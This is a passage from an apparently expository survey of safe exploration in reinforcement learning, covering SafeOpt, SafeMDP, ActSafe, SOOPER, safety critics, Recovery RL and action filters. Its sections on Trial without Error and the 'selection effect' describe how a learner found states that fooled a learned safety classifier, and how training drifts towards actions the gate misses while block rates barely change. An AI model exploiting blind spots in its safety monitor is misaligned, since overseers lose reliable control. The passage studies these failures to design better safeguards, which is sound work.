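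They proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, SafeOpt never tests an unsafe option and, after a finite number of tests, finds one within $\varepsilon$ of the best that it can safely reach. The proof needs a very large multiplier, however. Its square is

$$2B+300\,\gamma_t\log^3(t/\delta),$$

where $B$ limits how irregular the score function can be and $\gamma_t$ measures how much $t$ tests can reveal about it. At the tenth test, with $\delta=0.05$ and $\gamma_t=1$, the multiplier is over 200. The robot could then accept a speed with a predicted margin of 0.6 metres only if the uncertainty were below about 1.5 millimetres.

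Sui and colleagues first tested SafeOpt on 100 random functions drawn from a Gaussian process, so the model's assumptions were true by construction. Unsafe choices were very rare. On average, SafeOpt also did better than a simpler safe method that always tests the most promising safe option. The simpler method sometimes got stuck because it skipped low-scoring options at the edge of the safe set, which it had to test to expand the set.

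The other two tests replayed recorded data. One used film ratings, with the average rating as the threshold, and the other used the muscle responses of rats with spinal injuries to electrical stimulation. In both, a standard search method with no safety rule soon made unsafe choices, while SafeOpt explored much of the reachable set. For the stimulation test, Sui and colleagues fitted the kernel to data from 351 earlier stimulations. A clinic trying a new treatment would have no such data and would have to guess how quickly the response changes from one electrode setting to the next.

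*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) used SafeOpt to tune a flying robot's controller, starting from a safe setting. Such a controller has only a few parameters, whereas a neural network policy has thousands or millions.

### Why exploration can stop at a gap

Suppose the corridor robot's frame vibrates between 1.5 and 1.8 metres per second, which weakens the brakes' grip and reduces the margin to below 0.3 metres. Above 1.8, the vibration stops and the robot is safe again. The best speed may be 2, but SafeOpt will never find it. At 1.4 metres per second, a margin of 0.4 lets the algorithm accept speeds up to 1.5. At 1.5, the margin is exactly 0.3, the minimum safe value, so the algorithm can't accept any higher speed.

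A longer step would not get SafeOpt across the gap. If SafeOpt could use a measurement to classify a speed beyond the gap as safe, it would also classify every speed in between as safe, because those are closer to the measured speed. Some of those speeds are unsafe, so SafeOpt cannot classify any speed beyond the gap as safe if its bounds are correct. Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt's result with the best option it can safely reach, not the best option overall.

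Measurement error can create a gap in the known safe region even where every option is safe. If the learner can estimate margins only to within 0.05 metres, it cannot cross a stretch where the true margin dips to 0.32 metres, because its cautious estimate there is 0.27, which is below the required minimum. More measurements can remove this kind of gap, but to get past options that are actually unsafe, the learner needs outside information, such as a second safe starting point on the other side.

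### Getting there and back

In SafeOpt, one test does not affect the starting conditions of the next. According to *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018), this allows simpler algorithms and stronger guarantees. A robot moving through a building has a harder problem, because there may be no safe route into or out of a safe spot.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended SafeOpt to robots that must travel between states, with an algorithm called SafeMDP. A state joins the safe set only if the Gaussian process predicts that it is safe and the robot can reach it from the current safe set and return by a safe path. They proved that, with high probability, the robot never visits an unsafe state and still explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. The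 proof assumes that the robot knows exactly where each action will take it and that only the safety of the states is unknown.

SafeMDP was tested on a simulated rover using real terrain data from Mars. The area measured 120 by 70 metres and included a hill too steep to climb and a crater too steep to leave. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds without an unsafe action. A version that did not check whether the rover could return soon got stuck. One that ignored the slope limit crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move, as did random exploration. Another version obeyed both safety rules but did not seek out states that could enlarge the safe set, and it covered only a small part of the area.

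*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) defined safety as the ability to recover. A policy's region of attraction is a set of states from which it always returns to a target state without leaving the set. Control engineers establish such a region with a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like height above the bottom of a valley. If every step from every state below a certain height leads downhill, the system stays below that height and ends up at the target. Because the dynamics were uncertain, Berkenkamp and colleagues required the upper bound on the next height to be lower than the current height.

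"Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees" (Berkenkamp et al., 2017) proves that, with high probability, the estimated safe region lies inside the true one and the learner never leaves it while collecting data. In the paper's experiment, a small neural network learned to balance a simulated pendulum with a weak motor, starting from a model that had the wrong mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the estimated safe region had grown well beyond the initial one, and the pendulum had never fallen.

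The method checks the downhill condition on a grid of states. A pendulum has two state variables, its angle and speed, so 100 grid values for each give 10,000 points. A flying robot with twelve state variables would need $10^{24}$ points at the same spacing. Wendl, As and colleagues, who developed a later method in this line of work, also say the approach relies on someone resetting the system by hand at every time step.

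Neither experiment used the multiplier from its theorem. Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed it at 2, and Turchetta and colleagues used the square root of 2, about 1.4. These values are meant to make each step safe with high probability, whereas the theorems cover the whole run. If errors follow a normal distribution, the true value falls below a lower bound set 1.4 standard deviations below the estimate about 8% of the time. The rover had some extra protection because its safety threshold was a slope of 25 degrees, although it could climb 30.

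### From Gaussian processes to neural networks

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, applied the idea to whole policies. The learner models the dynamics, meaning how the state changes after each action, and keeps the set $\mathcal F_n$ of all models that are plausible after $n$ episodes. It may run a policy $\pi$ only if

$$\max_{f\in\mathcal F_n}J_c(\pi,f)\le d,$$

so the expected total cost has to stay within the limit even under the worst plausible model. Among the policies that pass, the learner first runs those that lead through the states where it is most uncertain. Later it switches to earning reward.

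As and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every policy run during learning meets the limit and the final policy is nearly the best that can be reached safely. Like the log barrier guarantee, theirs limits the average cost of every training policy. The number of episodes in the proof grows at least with the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number of episodes by at least 64.

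Using Gaussian processes, ActSafe learned to control a simulated pendulum and a pole on a moving cart in ten episodes each, without any safety violations. When As and colleagues removed the allowance for uncertainty, the same algorithm broke the safety limits. The allowance also lowered the final reward.

Gaussian processes become impractical with camera images and large amounts of data. For these, As and colleagues used several neural networks as world models, which learn to predict what happens next from a compressed representation of the images. The networks' disagreement serves as the estimate of uncertainty. The algorithm multiplies this disagreement by a weight that the designers tune and adds it to the predicted cost, instead of searching for the worst plausible model. This let them train a policy with 750,000 parameters. In simulated navigation tasks, the policy exceeded the cost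 limit much less than earlier methods, including Constrained Policy Optimization.

But the image-based version needs 200,000 steps of data before its safety requirement takes effect. According to As and colleagues, a network with random initial weights cannot ensure safety without some prior knowledge. They say a robot could collect this warm-up data under supervision, and it made up less than 5% of the total. A physical robot making one movement a second would still need more than two days to collect it.

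### A conservative policy as the starting point

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, replace the unprotected warm-up with a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data. They call it the policy prior. Their algorithm, SOOPER, uses it both as the safe start and as the fallback policy. At each step, a second policy proposes an action, and the robot takes it only if

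$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t Q_n(s_t,a_t)<d.$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the cost so far in the episode. $Q_n$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the robot takes this action and the prior policy then takes over. If the sum reaches the limit, the prior policy acts instead.

Suppose the corridor robot has used 1.2 seconds of its 2-second budget for time in the strip beside the stairwell. Ignoring the discount, the gate allows an action if the pessimistic estimate of further time in the strip is 0.6 seconds, because the total is 1.8. It rejects an action with an estimate of 0.9 seconds, because the total is 2.1. As the world model improves, the pessimistic estimates fall and the gate allows more actions.

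The proposing policy learns inside the world model. An imagined episode ends whenever the gate would intervene, and the policy then receives a conservative estimate of the return the prior would have obtained from that point. This rewards the policy for outperforming the prior without triggering the gate.

Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, SOOPER meets the cost limit in every episode. They also bounded its regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with the best safe policy. Over $N$ episodes, the regret grows at most in proportion to $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N$, where $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. If $\Gamma$ grows slowly enough, the average regret per episode shrinks to zero. ActSafe's guarantee on reward covers only the final policy, so many earlier episodes can earn low reward.

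This result compares SOOPER with the best safe policy overall, so exploration should not stop at a gap. A cost budget helps because a policy may pass through a region where it incurs cost if the total stays within the limit. The proof also assumes that the prior policy adds random noise to its actions, so that it occasionally tries every possible action. The regret bound contains a factor that depends on this noise. For a single control that ranges from −1 to 1, the factor can be below 2,000 if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, but it exceeds $10^{85}$ at 0.1. The theorem shows that learning eventually succeeds, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of how long a cautious robot would need.

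The experiments are more encouraging about speed. Wendl and colleagues ran each of them with five random seeds.

| Task | Source of the prior policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five simulated control tasks | Simulator with different dynamics | Within the cost limit on all five; reward equal to or above that of every other method that stayed within it |
| Balancing a pole from 64 × 64 greyscale images | Simulator with different dynamics | Within the limit; nearly optimal reward |
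| Simulated navigation | 2 million recorded steps | Within the limit; higher reward than the other methods |
| Real remote-controlled race car | Physics simulator | Within the limit; about twice the prior's reward |
| The same car | 25,000 recorded steps on the car | Within the limit; nearly optimal reward |

The car made 60 decisions a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Delays in its steering and position measurements made the task harder than the simulated ones. The recorded steps in the last row cover about ten minutes of driving. The experiment is good evidence that the approach can work on a fast physical machine, though it comes from one car and one task. The simulated results average the cost over 128 runs, so individual runs may have exceeded the limit.

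In a separate test of what the prior policy contributes beyond safety, Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal in a navigation task and compared SOOPER's prior with a hand-written fallback that brakes. Braking also kept the robot within the limit, but the robot learned more slowly. Policies that learned from scratch failed to solve the task in 200 episodes with either fallback.

### What the guarantees assume

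All these guarantees hold only if the learner starts from safe behaviour, harm varies smoothly with behaviour, the uncertainty estimates are calibrated, and the learner can observe a safety signal.

A safe starting point has become easier to get. SafeOpt needs one safe option, and Wendl and colleagues showed that a simulator or a modest set of recordings can supply a whole starting policy, called a prior. But the prior has to be safe in the real world as well as in its simulator. SOOPER stayed within its limits when the experimenters disturbed each control by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, which they attribute to sufficiently cautious priors.

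Smoothness lets the learner draw conclusions about behaviour it has not tried, but the user has to specify the smoothness in advance, through the kernel or the Lipschitz constant. Turchetta and colleagues had to tune their kernel before the rover was both safe and able to explore well. They could tune it because they had the map, which a rover on unknown ground would lack.

Calibration means that the error bars are wide enough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (Curi, Lederer and colleagues, 2022) defines a model as calibrated if, with high probability, the true dynamics lie within $\beta\sigma$ of the predicted ones for all states and actions at once. This is much stronger than being right on average. If a model predicts a margin of 0.6 metres with an uncertainty of 0.1, but the true margin is 0.2, the learner accepts an unsafe speed and gets no warning. A Gaussian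 process with a suitable kernel and multiplier $\beta$ provably meets the condition. No comparable proof exists for an ensemble of neural networks, and networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

The condition also assumes that the world stays the same. SafeOpt never loosens a bound, so a speed it classified as safe with new brakes is still classified as safe after the brakes wear out.

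The last premise is that the learner can measure safety, or at least compute the cost of each state and action. For example, a distance sensor can measure the corridor robot's stopping margin after every trial. Wendl and colleagues outline how to extend their proofs to a learned cost, but then the error bars on that cost must also be calibrated.

For robots that learn from images, calibration is probably the first assumption to fail. An engineer can usually provide a slow, careful policy, and bumpers or force sensors can detect many kinds of harm. But the uncertainty estimate comes from neural networks, whose disagreement is informative only after they have been trained on enough data. Even then, the estimate can be too low in unfamiliar conditions. ActSafe's warm-up is an example of this problem. SOOPER reduced the problem in its image-based test by starting with an image encoder already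 trained on the same kind of scene.

For language, the smoothness assumption is the first to fail. In a command that deletes a folder, adding or removing a single dot can change the target from a folder of temporary files to a system folder with the same name. Suppose the safe command scores 1, the harmful one scores 0 and the threshold is 0.3. Since one character can change the score by 1, the Lipschitz constant is at least 1 per character. The safe command's score can then establish the safety of another command only if the two differ by less than one character, which is impossible. Measuring distance in a neural network's internal representation could help, but only if that network already places harmful commands far from harmless ones.

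The log-barrier method of Chen and colleagues avoids this difficulty by taking steps in the model's parameters. A small parameter change slightly alters the probabilities of many answers, so average harm can change smoothly even though single texts do not.

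## Safety critics that screen each action

A safety critic is a neural network trained on examples of dangerous and harmless actions. A gate checks every proposed action against the critic's output. Unlike SafeOpt and its successors, this method needs neither trustworthy error bars nor harm that varies smoothly with behaviour. It works with camera images and large policies, but the quality of the examples limits the gate's accuracy.

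### A classifier that takes over from a person

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, built an early gate of this kind for three Atari games. Nothing in an Atari game is a real catastrophe, so they declared some outcomes catastrophic. In Pong it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner losing a life on the first level. A correction at the last moment can prevent any of these, so the overseer needed no skill at the games. The procedure had three steps:

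1. For about 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the learner proposed a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one and the learner received a penalty.
2. The team trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. They set its threshold to avoid missing any catastrophe, at the price of more false alarms.
3. The person left, and the Blocker screened every action for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

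In Pong and Space Invaders, the learner caused no catastrophes and still played well. Learners without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game.

Saunders and colleagues also tried penalizing catastrophic actions without blocking them. In Pong, the penalty was larger than the best possible episode score, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The learner still caused catastrophes at a low rate because neural networks forget. A learner that avoids the danger zone stops collecting data about it, and later updates can overwrite what it learned. Even after the learner had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3, so a gate has to stay on while a policy is still learning. Freezing the weights cut attempted catastrophes from 0.012 per episode to 0.003.

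Blocking worked less well in Road Runner, where a player who dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, which offers easier points than the second. The first Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner found another. It ran along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker presumably missed this because that position looks unlike the rest of the game, and the death rate rose almost to that of a learner with no oversight. The team spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. The learner still died about 100 times per million frames, compared with 2,000 before the correction and 5,000 without oversight.

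*UniIntervene++* (2026), a system for robots that train in the real world, automates more of the overseer's job. A learned agent decides when to intervene, which correction to make and when to return control, and it keeps learning alongside the policy. Unlike in the Atari experiments, a person remains as a backup.

### Predicting failure several steps ahead

The Blocker only had to recognise a catastrophe that was about to happen. A robot rolling towards a stairwell needs an earlier warning, which is what a safety critic provides. The idea predates deep learning: Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, cite a 2008 system by Alexander Hans and colleagues that learned a "safety function" from data and paired it with a backup policy. Their own critic satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of one step in terms of the next:

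$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)=I(s)+\big(1-I(s)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big].$$

Here $I(s)$ is 1 if the state $s$ is a failure, such as a robot lying on the stairs, and 0 otherwise. The next state is $s'$, and $a'$ is the action that the policy takes there. A failure scores 1, and any other state and action scores the average score of the next state and action, multiplied by the discount $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$. For each recorded step, training computes the right-hand side with a slightly older copy of the network and moves the network's output towards the result. Repeated passes spread the high score of a failure back to the actions that led to it.

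The discount factor determines how early the warning comes. With a discount factor of 0.8, a fall certain to happen in $k$ steps scores $0.8^k$. If the gate blocks scores above 0.3, it blocks an action that leads to a certain fall five steps later (0.33) but allows one that leads to a certain fall six steps later (0.26). A robot that needs seven steps to stop will therefore be blocked too late to avoid falling down the stairs. A larger discount factor gives more warning but also raises scores over more of the map, until safe and unsafe places are hard to tell apart.

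An action's score also depends on what the policy does afterwards. If the data come from a reckless policy, crashes often follow even cautious actions, so the critic learns to rate those actions as dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on the behaviour of the policy with the gate in place.

### Masking risky actions

Their method, Safety Q-functions, has two phases. The robot first learns an easier task in a setting where failures are tolerable, and the critic learns from those failures. During this phase the system prefers actions that score just below the risk threshold, because their outcomes are the most informative about where the boundary lies. The robot then learns the real task behind a gate:

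1. The policy proposes several candidate actions.
2. The critic scores them, and the gate discards those above the threshold.
3. The robot takes one of the remaining actions, chosen according to the policy's own probabilities.
4. If none remains, it takes the action with the lowest score.

A penalty in the training objective also pushes the policy towards actions that will pass.

All the tests took place in simulation. A point with noisy controls had to reach a goal past two lava pits, and it fell into one in about 1% of attempts while learning. A four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second had to reach 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, and a learner without a critic fell about three times as often. With the critic, a robot hand learning to rotate a cube dropped it less often than with any other method, but the unconstrained learner became better at the task. These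 figures exclude failures in the first phase.

Srinivasan and colleagues proved, under four assumptions, that every policy during the second phase stays below the risk threshold. They assumed that the critic is exactly right about everything it has experienced, that any action that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above the threshold, that a safe action always exists, and that the first phase covers every state and action that comes up in the second. The last assumption is the hardest to meet, because the second phase is meant to teach the robot something new, and a robot running faster gets into positions it never reached while walking. The experiments did not rely on these assumptions, and the researchers left unfamiliar inputs to future work.

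### Switching to a recovery policy

Masking can choose only among actions that the task policy proposes, and sometimes all of them are bad. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, added a fallback policy that learns only to lower the critic's score. The robot's action is

$$a_t=\begin{cases}a_t^{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t^{\text{task}})\le\varepsilon,\\ a_t^{\text{recovery}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

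The task policy learns from reward alone. How that works when another policy keeps taking over is a question for the next section.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks and on a physical surgical robot, which had to bring its instrument within 2 millimetres of a target without touching nearby obstacles, using only images from an overhead camera. In simulation, they compared it with an unconstrained learner and five safe methods, including Safety Q-functions, a fixed penalty and a Lagrangian penalty. Every method that used a critic started from the same failure data. They scored each method by dividing its successes by its violations over all of training. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation, and 3 times higher than the better of two alternatives on the robot, with three runs of each method. A high ratio can come from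 many successes as well as from few violations, so it is a poor guide to how many collisions to expect.

Thananjeyan and colleagues checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when each of the remaining violations happened. The ranges in the table cover two versions of the recovery policy.

| Task | Recorded steps before training | Steps with a violation | Later violations with the recovery policy in control |
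|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block without toppling others | 20,000 | 363 | 95–98% |
| Maze, position known | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83–86% |
| Maze, from images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 58–72% |
| Lift a block near a moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 27–55% |
| Surgical robot, from images | 6,000 | 649 | 0% |

In the first task, the critic nearly always flagged the danger, but the recovery policy could not prevent the accident, sometimes perhaps because the warning came too late. In such cases the gate could alert a person instead. In the only physical test in the set, on the surgical robot, the critic missed every collision that occurred, so a better recovery policy would not have helped. That result comes from a small sample on one machine.

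### Where the failures come from

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues note in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) that a learner with no initial data has to fail a few times. Developers can let it fail where failures do less damage, such as in a simulator or on a slow-moving, supervised robot, or they can use records of past accidents instead.

Thananjeyan and colleagues staged the failures in their training data. For the mazes and the surgical robot, a simple program put the robot in a random position and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In the block-lifting task, the method still worked well with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000, which would include about 18 violations if the share stayed the same. Training without any recorded failures did much worse. However, driving straight at obstacles produces one kind of crash, and a policy that has learned to move fast may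 crash in other ways. On the surgical robot, the collision records also depended on a learned network, which inferred contact from the robot's joint readings.

People can label dangerous actions before any harm occurs, as in the Atari experiments. The cost is their time, for which Saunders and colleagues give a formula:

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}.$$

In Pong, a person needed 0.8 seconds per observation ($t_{\text{human}}$), one observation in 166 was catastrophic ($\rho=166$), and the Blocker needed 120 catastrophic examples ($N_{\text{cat}}$). That comes to about 4.4 hours of human time. Once the learner had mostly stopped attempting catastrophes, $\rho$ rose to around 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. A policy that behaves well therefore provides few catastrophic examples for training the Blocker. Saunders and colleagues suggest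 using a learner that seeks out catastrophes early on, possibly in a simulator.

### How training finds the gate's blind spots

Suppose ten manoeuvres each carry a 4% risk of a fall, and the critic's estimates range from 1% to 7%. A gate that blocks any manoeuvre with an estimated risk above 2% allows only those whose risk the critic underestimates by at least half. Training makes this worse because the policy gets no reward for blocked manoeuvres but may get a large one for a dangerous manoeuvre that passes, which it then repeats. This drift towards actions whose risk the critic underestimates is the selection effect.

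The effect can be large even if the gate tests well at the start. Suppose one in a thousand of a million proposed actions is harmful. A gate that catches 99% of harmful actions (99% recall) stops 990 of them and lets 10 through. If it also has a 2% false-alarm rate, it blocks 19,980 of the 999,000 harmless actions, so about 95% of the actions it blocks are harmless.

Suppose the 10 missed actions are of a kind that the critic's training data lacked, and that they earn reward. The policy's harmful proposals gradually shift from the kinds that the gate catches to the kind that it misses. When the missed kind makes up 200 of every 1,000 harmful proposals, recall has fallen to 80% and 200 harmful actions get through, even though the gate hasn't changed. The number of blocked actions has fallen only from 20,970 to 20,780, so a developer who monitors the block rate would hardly notice.

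Road Runner fits this account closely. The Blocker worked for millions of frames and then failed in a way that increased the score, and Saunders and colleagues describe the learner as randomly searching for inputs that fool the classifier. This is a single case, though. In Pong, the Blocker stopped every catastrophe, even with a learner that the team had previously rewarded for entering the danger zone, which suggests that the effect is not inevitable. The danger zone in Pong is one strip of the screen, which leaves few places for a blind spot. The effect should matter most where harm takes many forms and some of those forms increase the reward.

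Searching for the safest action similarly tends to select actions whose risk the critic underestimates. If 100 candidate actions all have a true risk of 5%, and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the lowest estimate will be about 2.5%. Recovery RL's fallback policy searches for low scores in this way. As a partial defence, Thananjeyan and colleagues trained two critics and used the higher of their scores.

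### Overestimating risk on purpose

Bharadhwaj and colleagues built the defence into the critic's training. Their critic minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}[Q_C(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q_C(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q_C(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big],$$

where $y$ is the usual target from the Bellman equation. The first part lowers the scores of recorded actions and raises the scores of actions that the current policy would choose. Where the policy repeats what is in the data, the two cancel out. Where it proposes something new, the increase dominates. The critic is therefore most pessimistic about the actions towards which the policy is moving.

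The gate samples up to 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest score, whether or not it meets the threshold. The threshold is $(1-\gamma)(\chi-\hat V)$, where $\chi$ is the permitted failure rate per episode and $\hat V$ is the failure rate in the previous round. With $\gamma=0.99$, a permitted rate of 3% and a previous rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.0002. If the previous rate was above the permitted rate, the threshold is negative and no action can meet it, because the scores are probabilities.

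The tests covered five simulated tasks: steering a point around traps, steering a car around traps, pushing a block without toppling it, pushing one without leaving a marked area, and walking on four legs. The baselines were Constrained Policy Optimization, an unconstrained learner, a fixed penalty of 10 per failure, and an ensemble of ordinary critics. The conservative critic cut the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe methods and achieved similar or better task reward. Constrained Policy Optimization and the ensemble also came close to zero failures, but later in training.

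Failures still occurred when Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the failure limit to zero. The failure rate dropped below the chosen limits after about 500 episodes (up to 250,000 steps). They attribute the early failures mainly to errors the critic makes before it has enough data.

They also derived an upper bound on the failure probability after each update, which holds with high probability:

$$\chi+E+\zeta-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

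Here $E$ is the excess over the limit that Constrained Policy Optimization allows, and $\zeta$ is the error in the measured failure rate. The new quantity, $\Delta$, is the average amount by which the critic overstates the extra risk of the policy's actions. A large enough $\Delta$ cancels the excess.

The bound assumes that the overestimate is that large at every update, that every action taken meets the threshold, and that each policy stays close to the last. In the earlier example with $\gamma=0.99$, the excess was about 140, so cancelling it would take a $\Delta$ of 1.4. Risk runs from 0 to 1, so no useful critic could overestimate it by that much. Cutting the limit on policy change per update from 0.01 to 0.00005 would lower the required $\Delta$ to about 0.1. Even then, because $\Delta$ is an average, the critic could still miss risk in one corner of the screen.

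The condition on actions also fails in practice. A very pessimistic critic might reject every action and stop the robot altogether, so the gate checks at most 100 samples. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that this limit breaks the guarantee early in training.

### Caution where the data are thin

Overestimating risk makes a gate more conservative. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, point to a further cost: a critic that inflates risk everywhere gives a flat map, from which a policy cannot learn which way safety lies. Their Uncertain Safety Critic varies the pessimism with an estimate of epistemic uncertainty $u$, which measures how strongly a single example could change the critic's weights. The pessimistic part of the training objective gets the weight

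$$\log(1+u)\times\begin{cases}2 & \text{if the predicted cost is above average,}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The critic is most pessimistic where it has little data and predicts high cost. After each update, the method also fills in cost estimates for the most uncertain examples, using similar examples whose estimates are more certain.

This critic influences the policy through a Lagrangian penalty and does not block single actions. The table gives average reward and cost per episode.

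| Task (cost limit) | No safety critic | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to a goal, many hazards (5) | 8.74, cost 5.36 | 7.54, cost 5.65 | 8.65, cost 5.28 | 8.84, cost 5.05 |
| Press buttons, fewer hazards (5) | 6.20, cost 9.50 | 5.12, cost 5.96 | 5.48, cost 5.57 | 6.38, cost 6.01 |
| Press buttons, more hazards (5) | 7.51, cost 10.30 | 2.48, cost 4.04 | 6.45, cost 6.49 | 7.69, cost 6.32 |
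| Reach with a robot arm (5) | −4.36, cost 8.19 | 1.98, cost 3.18 | −1.53, cost 3.91 | 3.92, cost 3.20 |
| Run under a speed limit (0.1) | 5.71, cost 21.82 | 3.19, cost 0.32 | 4.13, cost 2.71 | 3.76, cost 0.20 |

Bethell and colleagues summarise the gain as about 40% fewer safety violations. That figure matches the easier button task, where cost was 6.01, compared with 9.50 for a learner with no safety critic. The ordinary and conservative critics had slightly lower costs than the new one on that task. The new critic's stronger result is in reward, where it earned more than the conservative critic on four of these five tasks, with lower cost on all but the easier button task. It still exceeded the cost limit on four of the five, and many of the differences are small compared with the variation between results.

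### When no action is safe

The critics of Srinivasan, Thananjeyan and Bharadhwaj rate an action by what the current policy would do next. An action can therefore look dangerous just because the policy would handle the aftermath badly. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, removed this source of conservatism by assuming the best available continuation:

$$Q_h(s,a)=\max\Big\{h(s),\ \min_{a'}Q_h(s',a')\Big\}.$$

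The harm function $h(s)$ is positive in unsafe states and larger for worse ones. It might measure how far any part of a robot has entered a space where a person is standing. $Q_h$ resembles the safety value that Tayal and Nambi use, with the sign reversed, so a value of zero or less means that some safe continuation exists. Since it's impossible to evaluate a neural network on every possible $a'$, a second network, the backup policy, learns to output the least harmful action.

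FAITH's gate is a third network, which adds a correction to the proposed action. It learns to make the smallest correction that keeps the predicted harm below zero. If no action can keep it below zero, the same training objective favours the action with the least predicted harm. A failure probability would help little in that case, because it may be near 1 for every action.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues tested FAITH on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to stay out of protected areas. In the walking task, 99.95% of 4,096 runs were safe with FAITH, compared with 80.37% without a filter, and the robot kept 97% of the unfiltered reward. A conventional filter based on a simplified model of the robot did nearly as well, with 99.71% of runs safe and almost the same reward. When the experimenters pushed the robot at the start, FAITH kept 85.45% of runs safe, partly by letting the robot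 fall away from the protected area, and earned less reward. The best conventional filter kept 84.52% safe. All these figures measure the safety and reward of finished policies, not the harm that occurred during training. The tests on a physical humanoid were demonstrations without failure counts.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues call a passing score a "learned practical safety estimate instead of a formal certificate", because both the discount used in training and the network's errors can make it wrong. The score also depends on the training data. During training, FAITH sometimes switches control of the robot to the backup policy, which gives the critic data on what happens after that policy's actions. In one of their tests, on a system with only a position and a velocity, leaving out this data lowered the share of safe runs from 100% to an average of 84% across three rounds of training.

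## What a policy learns when its actions are filtered

What a policy learns when its actions are filtered depends on how the training data record the filter's corrections. Suppose the corridor robot is close to the stairwell, where the fastest safe speed towards the edge is 0.5 metres per second. The policy proposes 1.0, the filter substitutes 0.5, and the robot receives its reward. If the data pair that reward with the proposed speed, the policy gets credit for a speed at which the robot never moved. If the filter works every time, the data also contain no falls, so nothing in them shows that the stairs are dangerous, and the policy may be safe only while the filter is on.

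### Which action gets the credit

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) lists four things a learner can record after a filter corrects its action: the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty, the executed action, or both the penalised proposal and the executed action.

Recording the proposed action treats the filter as part of the environment. In the corridor, proposing a speed of 1.0 produces 0.5, which an ordinary learning algorithm can handle. But proposing 0.6 or 2.0 also produces 0.5, with the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. Many policies improve by following the slope of a critic's score, and an accurate critic gives all these proposals the same score, so there is no slope to follow. If the best speed is 0.4, a policy that always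 proposes 1.0 gets no signal to slow down. An inaccurate critic can do better here, because its errors may leave some slope.

Recording the executed action credits the right speed. But the data then include no speed above 0.5, so the critic's scores for faster speeds are guesses, and the policy may keep proposing those speeds. This choice also suits only off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions that another policy chose, because on-policy algorithms assume that the current policy chose every action in the data. In tests on a simulated flying robot, Krasowski and colleagues found that learning from executed actions helped when the filter picked the nearest safe action but hurt when it picked a safe action at random, perhaps because the policy itself would rarely have chosen that action.

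### The nearest safe action

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, made the correction as small as possible. Their safety layer, an early learned filter of this kind, predicts how an action $a$ will change a measured safety signal $c$:

$$c(s')\approx c(s)+g(s)^\top a.$$

A neural network supplies the sensitivities $g(s)$. If the prediction exceeds the limit $C$, the layer moves the action to the nearest one that meets it:

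$$a^*=a-\lambda\,g(s),\qquad \lambda=\max\left(0,\ \frac{c(s)+g(s)^\top a-C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right).$$

Let the signal be minus the distance to the stairs. The robot is 0.5 metres away and must stay at least 0.3 metres away, so $c=-0.5$ and $C=-0.3$. Each step lasts 0.2 seconds, so $g=0.2$. A proposed speed of 1.5 metres per second would bring the signal to −0.2, over the limit. The formula gives $\lambda=2.5$ and a corrected speed of 1.0 metres per second, which takes the robot exactly to the limit.

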